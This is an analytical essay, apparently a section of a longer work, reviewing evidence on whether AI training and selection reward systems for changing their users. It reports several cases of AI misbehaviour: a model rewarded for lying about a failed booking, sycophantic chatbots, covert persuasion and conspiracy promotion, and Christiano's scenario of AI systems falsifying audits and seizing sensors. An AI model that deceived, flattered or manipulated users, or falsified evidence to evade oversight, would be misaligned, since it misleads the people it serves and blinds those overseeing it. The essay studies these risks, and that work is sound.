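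Denton and colleagues want developers to train for people's long-term well-being, which would weaken the one-step objection. A system would then get credit for changes in its users over months or years, including good ones such as learning a skill. But if developers measured well-being by asking users how satisfied they were, the system could also raise its score by lowering users' expectations, as Alice's assistant did. Denton and colleagues recognize part of this problem, noting that recommender companies moved from counting clicks to pursuing long-term value but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the service.

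### Taking the incentive away

Developers need not accept these incentives. Farquhar and colleagues proposed a way to train a system so that it gains nothing by changing "delicate state", which is anything hard to set a good target for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. They first tested it on an imaginary agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push him into the river. Ordinary training teaches it to push him. The new method scores every move as if the person were still on the path, so pushing him gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If he ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way.

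For a recommender, this means scoring each recommendation by the tastes users would have had anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had used. Users' interests drifted less, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 percent longer. But interests drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change users is therefore enough only if a system does little harm by accident. The method also needs an estimate of how people would have developed under different recommendations. Experiments alone cannot provide this estimate beyond a single step, so developers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

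Developers must also decide whose preferences to use for scoring, and Carroll and colleagues found problems with all eight of the options they compared in 2024. Scoring by a person's original preferences protects Bob if he dislikes conspiracy theories when training begins, but if he already believes them, it rewards the system for keeping him that way. The strictest option allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no AI system, which in Bob's case means doing nothing. It could also rule out much useful tutoring or therapy, where people use the system because they want to change.

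*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes letting people set their own limits through meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their preferences may change. For example, Bob might accept arguments about politics from a system but forbid it to move his views beyond some limit. This would work best if he chose the limit before using the system, since using it could also change his meta-preferences.

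### How selection can favour steering

A company can remove the incentive to change users from its training and bring it back when it chooses which version to release. Suppose two versions of a recommender each make 100 recommendations a week. Version A gets 50 clicks every week. Version B gets 48 in its first week, but it narrows its users' tastes and gets 50, 53 and 55 in the next three. Over four weeks, A gets 200 clicks and B gets 206. If the company tests both for four weeks and keeps the one with more clicks, it will choose B. Neither version has to plan this, and the staff may think that B just predicts what users like better.

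This is the main reply to the one-step objection, and population-based training did much the same thing in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Whether it applies to a real company depends on how the company runs its tests. If each user stays with one version for the whole month, B benefits from having changed its own users. If the company reshuffles users every day, A gets many of the people whose tastes B has narrowed, and B loses its advantage. Krueger and colleagues tried a similar reshuffling as a remedy. It worked well in their simple tests but failed in the simulated news service. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the news experiment, reshuffling eventually led to more drift in users' interests.

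Retraining alone can change people and leave the change in place, as it did with the lender's borrowers. Selection between versions has a stronger effect because it can favour whichever change raises the score.

Denton and colleagues describe a move from clicks to long-term use as the measure of success. That move makes this kind of selection more plausible, because when a company compares versions by how many users stay, slow changes in those users can affect the result. The experiments on recommenders show that selection can favour steering, but they all used simulated people, so they don't establish how often companies' product tests last long enough, or detect small enough differences, for that to happen.

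### Goals that opinion does not alter

The argument largely doesn't apply to many AI systems, because developers can check the systems' work against something that doesn't depend on what people think. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof whether or not anyone likes it, and a program passes or fails its tests. A model may still game such a check, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. That would be a fault in the measure, but training wouldn't reward the model for making programmers more predictable or easier to please.

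The same remedy would have worked for the failed flight booking in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The model was rewarded for lying because the simulated user could not see whether the booking had gone through. If the developers had scored the model on the airline's record instead of the user's rating, it would not have been rewarded for the lie.

Training a system on a factual measure removes its incentive to change people only if changing people cannot change the fact. Whether a borrower repaid is a fact, but the lender's forecast helped determine it. The number of users who return to an app next month is also a fact, and a system can raise it by making people dependent on the app.

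Developers' training rewards changing people much more in some uses of AI than in others. The incentive is clearest for recommenders that companies train or select on long-term engagement. It is weaker for language models that learn from ratings of single answers, where flattery usually raises ratings sooner than changing someone's tastes would. It is close to absent for proofs and tested code. Advice and companionship are harder to classify, because a user's own reaction is often the only measure available, and developers are only beginning to train on how people react over many conversations.

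## How far AI systems have changed the people they measure

Even if training rewards a recommender for narrowing its users' tastes, the recommender must also be able to narrow them. The argument's second premise is therefore that AI systems have enough influence to change people. Its third is that people change to fit the model more than they game or resist it. Researchers have tested parts of both premises on real people.

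In many of these experiments, people produce something, such as an essay or a description of themselves, while an AI judges or helps them. This can change what they produce without changing them. A job applicant, for example, can act differently for an AI assessor and stop afterwards. What people do later, with no AI involved, is better evidence of whether they have changed.

### Applicants who expect an AI to judge them

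*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found across 12 studies with 13,342 participants that people describe themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI will assess them. In a field test, 278 freelancers applied for a job planning an event. On a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human recruiter. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment on a commercial website, so they repeated the comparison under controlled conditions.

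In the most informative of the controlled studies, participants were randomly told that an AI would assess them, that a human would, or nothing about assessment. Their self-descriptions had an average analytical score of 5.85 for an AI assessor, 5.60 for a human and 5.42 for those told nothing. At least four days later, 1,138 of the participants described themselves again to an AI or a human. Those who switched assessors averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human. They described themselves as more analytical when they switched to the AI and less analytical when they switched to the human, which would be odd if the first assessment had made them more analytical.

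The applicants were therefore gaming the assessment, but nobody had told them what the AI rewarded, so they relied on a common belief that machines value logic. When the researchers asked people to think of reasons the AI might be good at the opposite of what they expected, the effect disappeared. These applicants moved towards a model they had imagined, whereas the third premise requires people to move towards the actual one.

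Their behaviour could still change who gets a job. If an employer required an analytical score above 6, then 27 percent of participants would qualify only when an AI assessed them. An employer who took the ten highest scorers would make fewer mistakes, and none if everybody exaggerated by the same amount. But the effect was stronger among younger people, so some applicants would probably gain places at the expense of others. Telling applicants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect without removing it. The European Union and New York City require employers to disclose their use of AI assessment, and this disclosure may prompt applicants to change how they present themselves.

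Applicants can also let a model write for them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widespread. They had several language models rewrite each résumé and then choose between versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for the quality of the content. On the paper's measure, this bias ranged from 67 to 82 percent across the major models. The preference was less consistent when models compared their own résumés with those of other models.

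Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. An applicant who used the same model as the employer was 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than an equally qualified applicant who wrote his own résumé. If the second applicant had a 10 percent chance, the first would have a 12 to 16 percent chance.

Xu and colleagues think models favour their own writing partly because they can recognize it. Telling a model to ignore where a résumé came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 percent. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) explains a similar bias in cover letters somewhat differently, tracing it to particular features of style that evaluators reward or penalize. It finds little sign of anything else that identifies the writer. If so, an applicant could gain the same advantage by learning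 those features and writing the letter himself.

These two studies measured what AI screeners reward, but did not observe how applicants respond. An applicant who has a chatbot write his letter from his career history still has the same career, but the letter is worse evidence of how well he writes. Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds of hiring could entrench the favoured style. That could happen without anyone changing how they write, if screeners kept rejecting people who wrote differently.

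### Writing with an AI's suggestions

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote without suggestions, and others saw suggestions from the model GPT-4o whenever they paused. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

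Indian and American essays became more alike with AI suggestions, their average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1. Indian essays moved towards the Americans' unaided style more than American essays moved towards the Indians'. A program trained to identify a writer's country was right about 91 percent of the time without suggestions and 84 percent with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent, where always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 percent. Indians who wrote about the festival of Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

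Much of this change was in text the participants had not composed. On average, about half of each Indian essay and 42 percent of each American essay came from accepted suggestions, and people who accept similar phrases will produce similar essays whatever they think. The similarity scores also look more precise than they are, because comparing every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic produced 2,784 comparisons from only 53 people writing without AI.

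Suggestions may have changed what people chose to write about, as well as how they wrote, but the evidence is slight. Three of the 36 Indians who had suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, while none of those who wrote alone did. Among Indians without suggestions, 54 percent wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 44 percent of those with them, a difference of only a few people. Many participants resisted the suggestions, and none of the Indians wrote about the first celebrity the model suggested. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask anyone to write again without the AI, so they could not test whether any change lasted.

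People who let AI do more of their writing may also let it shape the opinion they express. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and allowed 55 of them, chosen at random, to use a language model as they wished. Roughly half of those 55 used it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 69 percent higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

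The researchers did not choose who would use the model heavily, though, and people with no opinion about money and happiness have more reason to let a machine write the essay. Comparing all 55 with the other 45 would have avoided this problem. People who used the model lightly wrote essays that resembled those written without it.

In a second test, which gave the writers no choice, Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021. The models changed the essays far more than the students had in their own revisions, and moved them in a common direction. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes changed a student's conclusion. This is strong evidence that models alter texts, but the revisions could not have changed the students' opinions, because the students had finished writing years earlier.

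A change in the text can mislead anyone who uses it to judge what people think. A detection tool classified 21 percent of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026 as written by AI. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI reviews of the same 9,000 or so papers. The AI reviews gave scores about a point higher and put less weight on clarity and significance. An organizer unaware of this might conclude that scientists had changed their standards, when some of them had used AI to write their reviews.

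### Which choices people hand over

A programmer's ideas are easier to separate from their expression than an essayist's. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, so he could compare the programs by both their wording and their approach.

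The clearest convergence was in a choice that hardly matters. Programmers often set a "seed", a number that makes a program's random steps repeatable, and usually treat any number as equally good. Many chose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 42 percent of programs with a seed used that number, and by May 2026 the share was 91.9 percent. It had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month, and afterwards rose by about 1.2. (Burtch gives 0.92 as the later rate, but in his regression that is the increase over the earlier one.)

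The wording of the programs also became more alike, especially variable names and the routine code for loading data and drawing graphs. Burtch found no significant convergence in how contestants approached the problem. The wording converged even among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT was released, so an influx of beginners does not explain it. He thinks people decide for themselves how to solve the problem and leave the details to the assistant, so only the details converge.

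Contests reward people for trying something different, but programmers elsewhere may be happy to leave the method to the AI as well. There is a hint of this in Burtch's data, where approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more signs of AI-written code, though the association was only about half as strong as the one for wording. But his main result has a parallel in prose. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that style had become more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

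### Words that people keep using

Speech is a better test of lasting change, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for words that ChatGPT favoured, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). A later version covers 737,083 hours of conversation from podcasts up to April 2026. For each word, the researchers estimated how often people would have used it without ChatGPT, using a combination of other words that had followed the same trend until ChatGPT's release.

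Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts after its release. The increase was statistically credible for 13 of them. The table shows how far use of "delve" was above or below the estimate, first about a year after the release and then in the most recent six months.

| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
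| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After the game and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

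This is the best evidence so far that an AI can change people themselves, and not only what they produce with its help. But the experiment tested people minutes later, and they pick up words from human partners to a similar extent. People lose nothing by saying "mug" instead of "cup", so the result is weak evidence that they would give up something they cared about. OpenAI had nothing obvious to gain from people saying "delve" in podcasts, so that change looks like an accident, which could happen without the incentives that the first premise describes.

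The decline of "delve" counts against the third premise. Newer models used the word less, which could explain a return to old habits but not a fall well below the estimate. The size of the fall suggests that some speakers began to avoid the word once newspapers and social media had made it a well-known sign of AI writing. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", attracted less attention and remained more common. People seem to resist an influence more readily when they can recognize it.

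### Open and covert persuasion

AI systems that openly argue for a position are better at changing minds than the most skilled people researchers have tested against them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems beat professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real money for Save the Children. Its advantage apparently came from how much information it could supply. After coaching, the experts tied with an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

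In experiments on conspiracy theories, information again mattered most. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that argued against a theory the user believed. Only the version told not to use evidence did clearly worse. A version that supplied facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade lowered belief by 11.6 points. People who give up a false belief because of good evidence have changed, but in the way we would hope a good teacher would change them.

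AI systems can also use this skill to mislead. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI changed average belief substantially in both directions. People it had argued into the theory rated it as more informative than did people it had argued out of it, and they came away trusting AI more. Training on those ratings would have favoured the misleading version. Later corrections undid the damage, however, and telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

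People's assumptions about AI may also make them easier to persuade. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, though a language model wrote all the replies. People argued less with the supposed AI, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

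Some of a chatbot's effect on people's opinions lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 percent of the change in people's political opinions remained a month after a conversation with GPT-4o. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points over five weeks, so 57 percent remained. But a video of a human advocate had about the same effect, both immediately and five weeks later.

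All these conversations were meant to persuade from the start. A field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, comes closer to the worry that AI systems quietly reshape their users. In it, 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's view without saying it was trying to persuade them. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

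Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If open persuasion faded as fast as it did in the two earlier studies, 8 to 12 of the 21 points would remain after about a month, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved.

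The covert chatbot may have failed mainly because it could not argue about the policy with anyone who never raised it. Real chatbots have the same limit. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force people into a persuasive conversation, and they conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. For politics, their result is the most direct evidence against the second premise. Still, a one-point effect could decide a close vote if it held across tens of millions of users, and a covert chatbot might do better on matters that its users raise every day, such as their work or relationships.

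Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the power measured in these studies has not appeared in the real world. An effect as small as the covert one would be very hard to detect in election results, so its apparent absence is weak evidence against it, though a large effect would be easier to detect.

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them reduces its influence only in some cases. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a label alone also did little. But when people could read the chatbot's purpose and instructions before they began, it persuaded them less on all 60 British policy issues in the study. People who know that somebody told the chatbot to defend one side have a reason to discount its arguments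 about policy. That reason is weaker when the chatbot is correcting a factual mistake.

A system that gained from predictable users would also gain if they held their views firmly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations with an AI meant to either strengthen or weaken people's existing opinions. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their opinions for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could raise it.

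People may also follow an AI's advice without changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to discuss inflation and their own finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant usually advised them to spend less. The conversations changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but hardly changed their explanations of inflation or their understanding of economics, so measuring only opinions would have missed most of the AI's influence.

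### Recommendations and flattery

Recommendations changed real viewers less than simulated ones. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (PNAS, 2025), Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Across four experiments, even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's opinions about policy.

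The exposure was short, and a recommender trained over months might have effects that such a short experiment could not detect. Most recommenders also aren't designed to influence opinions about policy. A video site can benefit when a user comes to prefer one kind of video, even if the way she votes doesn't change.

Experiments on flattery come closer to the incentive in the first premise because they measure both approval and personal change. Cheng and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

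A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would reward it for making people more stubborn. The experiments measured what people intended to do after a brief exchange, so they do not show how many relationships suffered. The chatbot moved towards each user's existing view and made the user surer of it, rather than moving users towards a standard answer. Two people on opposite sides of a quarrel could both come away more certain and no more alike.

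### Fitting the surroundings to the machine

People can also change their surroundings, rather than themselves, to suit an AI system. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping" in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014). In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. A dishwasher cannot wash up at a sink as a person does, but it works because engineers put a box around a simple machine and people stack their plates to suit it.

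Some website owners now do something similar for language models. Menus, advertisements and scripts make ordinary web pages awkward for a model to read, so in 2024 the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed that sites add a file called llms.txt. The file briefly describes the site in plain text and links to simplified versions of its pages. Software companies, including Anthropic, have since published such files for their technical documentation.

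The site keeps its ordinary pages for people and adds a second version for machines, much as English people once had both a local and an official name. The official name prevailed, and the machine version could too if most visitors were AI agents. The site's owner would then have a reason to drop whatever agents ignore, such as photographs or jokes. Nobody's tastes would have to change, but people who still visited the site would find less meant for them.

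### Greater reach and less compulsion

Abdulhai and colleagues report that more than a billion people use language models every week. No government described by Scott dealt with so many people so often. But a chatbot user loses almost nothing by ignoring a suggestion. Participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues turned down 88 percent of the suggestions they saw, nearly always by continuing to type. They could also have closed the program, whereas a Filipino who wanted to sell a field under his old name could not turn to another government.

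Chatbots therefore have to rely on convenience, habit and trust. These can be powerful, as the spread of the number 42 shows, but they work best on choices people care little about, whereas Clavería's rule applied even to people who cared a great deal about their old names.

This contrast does not hold when an institution uses AI to decide what people get. An applicant cannot choose which model reads his résumé. If one employer's model scores his style poorly, he can apply elsewhere, but Burtch notes that when many employers or lenders share a model, they also share its errors. All of them could then turn away a person whom the model misjudges, so he would be under pressure to write in the style it scores highly, even though no law required it.

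Credit gives people a strong reason to conform and some idea of how. American law entitles a rejected applicant to know the lender's main reasons. If he learns that he owes too much on his cards, he can pay some of it off, which lowers his actual risk as well as his measured risk. In other systems, people can fake the change more easily. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hypothetical patient who knows that a hospital gives extra care to people at high risk of returning, and so exaggerates his symptoms before he goes home. Someone who needs a public benefit could likewise exaggerate his answers to an official's questionnaire.

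In some welfare decisions, people cannot change to fit the measure or pretend to fit it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used to flag suspicious childcare benefit claims. The model gave higher risk scores to people who were not Dutch citizens. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded money back, which drove many families into debt. These parents had far more at stake than chatbot users do, but the authority did not tell them how the model worked, and non-citizens probably could not have gained Dutch citizenship in time to lower their scores.

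## When conformity hides a failing measure, and what exposes it

A parent whom the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused of fraud knew the accusation was false and could tell a lawyer or a journalist. The argument's fourth premise is about failures that nobody is able to recognize and report in this way. It is that once people have changed to fit a bad measure, overseers no longer have the evidence that would lead them to correct it.

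Evidence that a measure is failing can disappear in four ways. The outcome may change to match the prediction, somebody may lose the old record, whatever did not fit may go away, or the people who judge the results may change their standards.

When a prediction changes the outcome to match it, past records can still reveal the change. The lender whose forecasts doubled its default rate would pass any test of accuracy, but anyone who had kept the old rate could see the increase. However, engineers' usual explanation for such a change can miss the model's role. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a model's effect on people commonly shows up as "distribution shift", the general term for data that no longer resemble what the model learned from. An engineer who blames the economy for the shift will retrain the model to fit the higher default rate.

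Losing the old record therefore makes the other problems worse. Spanish officials in the Philippines lost theirs by not writing people's previous names beside the new ones. A company can do the same by deleting old logs or changing how it counts its users.

When unhappy people leave, the average rating rises. Suppose 60 of an app's 100 users rate it 8 out of 10 and the other 40 rate it 3, for an average of 6. If 30 of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to about 7.3, though nobody likes the app any better. If 30 new users who rate it 8 then join, the app again has 100 users, and its average is 7.5.

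A change in the judges is harder to detect, because it can hide a failure even from someone with complete records on everyone.

### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used this story to explain "adaptive preferences", which are wants that people adjust to what they can get, without intending to or noticing. If a planner asked the fox whether he lacked anything, the fox would say no. Elster therefore asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if a lack of options has already shaped those wants.

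The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows generally had the harder life. Those answers alone can't show which group was healthier. Sen gave better evidence in a 2002 *BMJ* article that compared self-reported illness with life expectancy across Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar died much younger and reported far less. Kerala had better schools and more medical care, so its people were probably quicker to recognize an illness. A government that judged health services by how much illness people reported would have rated Bihar's above Kerala's.

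Changed preferences can also be improvements. A music student may come to enjoy Bartók partly because her teacher set out to change her tastes. Many people who become disabled say after a while that their lives are good, and an outsider who dismisses this as sour grapes may know less about those lives than they do. If overseers could discount anyone's satisfaction by calling it adaptive, they could justify almost any measure.

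Elster tried to separate adaptation from learning by asking whether a person's preference changes when a lost option returns. If the fox eats the grapes once somebody lowers the branch, he had only adapted. A woman who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the country, won't change her mind because a city flat becomes available. But someone has to restore the option to run this test, and it misses anyone who has adapted so thoroughly that he would still refuse. Sen looked instead at what people are able to do and be, such as living a long life, whatever they say about it. Somebody then has to choose which abilities count, and Sen left much of that choice to public discussion, where the participants may have adapted too.

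So a company that trains an AI on approval can't tell whether it has served its users by looking only at their new preferences, which may favour an AI that misled them, or only at their old ones.

The company could at least find out whether its raters' scoring had changed by having raters score the same set of old answers every year. Examiners do something similar when they repeat old questions in new tests to compare one year's candidates with another's. Suppose a model's answers averaged 4 out of 10 in 2025, and a new model's answers average 7 in 2028. If the 2028 raters give the old answers an average of 6, two of the three points gained come from a change in the raters. The company would still have to decide which year's raters were right.

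### The forest that came to match its tables

German officials in the late eighteenth century feared a shortage of wood and wanted to know how much their forests would yield. Scott describes how Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants side by side through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They put a nail in every tree, then counted the nails left over. An assistant who set out with 200 red nails and came back with 60 had marked 140 trees of the size assigned to red. Mathematicians worked out how much timber a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters could then use tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

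Foresters next began to grow forests that fitted the tables. They replaced old woodland, about three-quarters of it broadleaf, with straight rows of same-age conifers, mostly Norway spruce. Villagers lost grazing, food, raw materials and medicines, which the tables left out. The tables did include wood, and the first planting produced a great deal of it. A crop could take eighty years to mature, so most of the men who planted the spruce never saw how a second crop grew. Scott quotes an estimate that the harm took about a century to show clearly, and that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 percent. According to Scott, the first trees had drawn on soil that the old forest had built up.

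The foresters' own measure eventually exposed this loss, because they were counting the thing that declined. It never exposed the villagers' losses.

Later research complicates this history. German foresters were already warning about disease and exhausted soil in the 1880s, and some scientists opposed pure conifer forests in the name of rational management. Henrik Hesselman, who became director of Sweden's forest research institute, argued in the 1920s that foresters should choose trees and methods to suit each site's soil. Scott also applies the word *Waldsterben* (forest death) to the failing plantations, but Germans mostly used it from about 1980 for damage they blamed on air pollution.

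Forest scientists also doubt that the decline was general. Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, found that obvious declines were rare and attributed them to poor soil management. Evans, in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, found no widespread evidence of falling yields and mostly blamed bad practice where yields did fall. For example, in plantations of one tropical species, the soil eroded by 0.8 tonnes per hectare a year where people left dead leaves and undergrowth in place and by 79.8 tonnes where they cleared them away. On permanent plots in south-western Sweden, second-generation spruce grew about 40 percent more wood in its first forty years than the first generation had.

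But a rising yield does not prove that the soil is healthy. Evans raises the possibility that better seedlings, fertilizer and extra carbon dioxide could disguise damage to a site, and nitrogen from polluted air probably helped the Swedish trees. Suppose a first crop yields 800 cubic metres per hectare. Soil damage then cuts growth by 25 percent, while better seedlings and nitrogen raise it by 40 percent. The second crop yields 840 (800 × 0.75 × 1.4), so the forester records a gain of 5 percent, although undamaged soil would have yielded 1,120.

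Foresters often lack the records to settle the matter. Evans says they rarely keep records from one crop to the next and often cannot tell exactly where the old sample plots were. Most comparisons between crops began because somebody already suspected a problem, which would exaggerate the decline. Evans takes the lack of records elsewhere as a sign that nobody there was very worried. This is weak reassurance, because an unmeasured decline would also leave no record.

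### Records that revealed a failure

Unlike the foresters' trees, people could object to how they were measured. Scott, citing the historian James Collins, reports that people in seventeenth-century France often did not pay the main direct land tax at all, and that no community paid more than a third of what it owed. The king's ministers could tell from unpaid bills and revolts that something was wrong with the assessments, but not what. A village might have had a bad harvest or might be hiding a good one, and the ministers had no comparable figures to tell them which. They often made up the shortfall with forced loans, or quartered soldiers on a town until it was close to ruin. In this case, more legibility would have helped to correct the measure.

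Official records have also revealed things nobody was looking for. In 1981, American doctors who needed pentamidine, a drug for a rare pneumonia, generally had to request it from the federal Centers for Disease Control and explain why. A technician there, Sandra Ford, noticed repeated requests for young men with no known reason for a weakened immune system. These men were among the first recognized AIDS patients. Ford could see the pattern because one office received all the requests and doctors could leave the cause unexplained. If the form had made them choose from a list of known causes, the new disease might have stayed hidden in the same records.

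### Success on every measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people could lose control of AI systems while their measures of success kept improving. Christiano points out that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help him work out whether he should. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects easily measured goals to crowd out the others. The police, for example, might eventually reduce complaints by suppressing them and make people feel safer by hiding their own failures.

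For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the measures. As the world became more complicated, they would need AI for that work too, and would have to judge the AI by results that were easy to measure. Christiano thinks most people might never agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for some time.

His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) is mostly about the checks. Early failures in the story are easy to fix. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. Developers start penalizing any result that later turns out to be false, and they add cameras, audits, and audits of the auditors. This works well until machines are building the sensors and people can no longer tell a real warning from a bogus one. Some AI auditors say there is no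 problem, while others, trained to be sceptical, always say there is one but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Finally, the machines seize the sensors and data centres, and the reports show no trace of it.

In this second story, people lose the evidence because machines falsify it, not because people have changed to suit the machines. It is more like the inflated body counts from Vietnam than like a town that adopted its official surnames. Overseers could therefore be deceived even if the third premise were false and nobody ever conformed, and evidence that people conform does little to make this story more likely.

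In Christiano's story, alignment is harder than he expected, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. He placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three scales, and did not offer it as a forecast. If the scales were independent, a world at least that extreme on all three would have a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 125. This does not estimate the overall risk, because the scales are probably not independent and he thought many variations would end in much the same way. He also assumed about three years of very rapid change, and thought slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

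### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within five days because it flattered people. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes apparently weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

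The update did well on the checks that OpenAI relied on most. Its scores on standard test questions generally looked good, and the few users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no release test for it. It launched the update because users had responded well.

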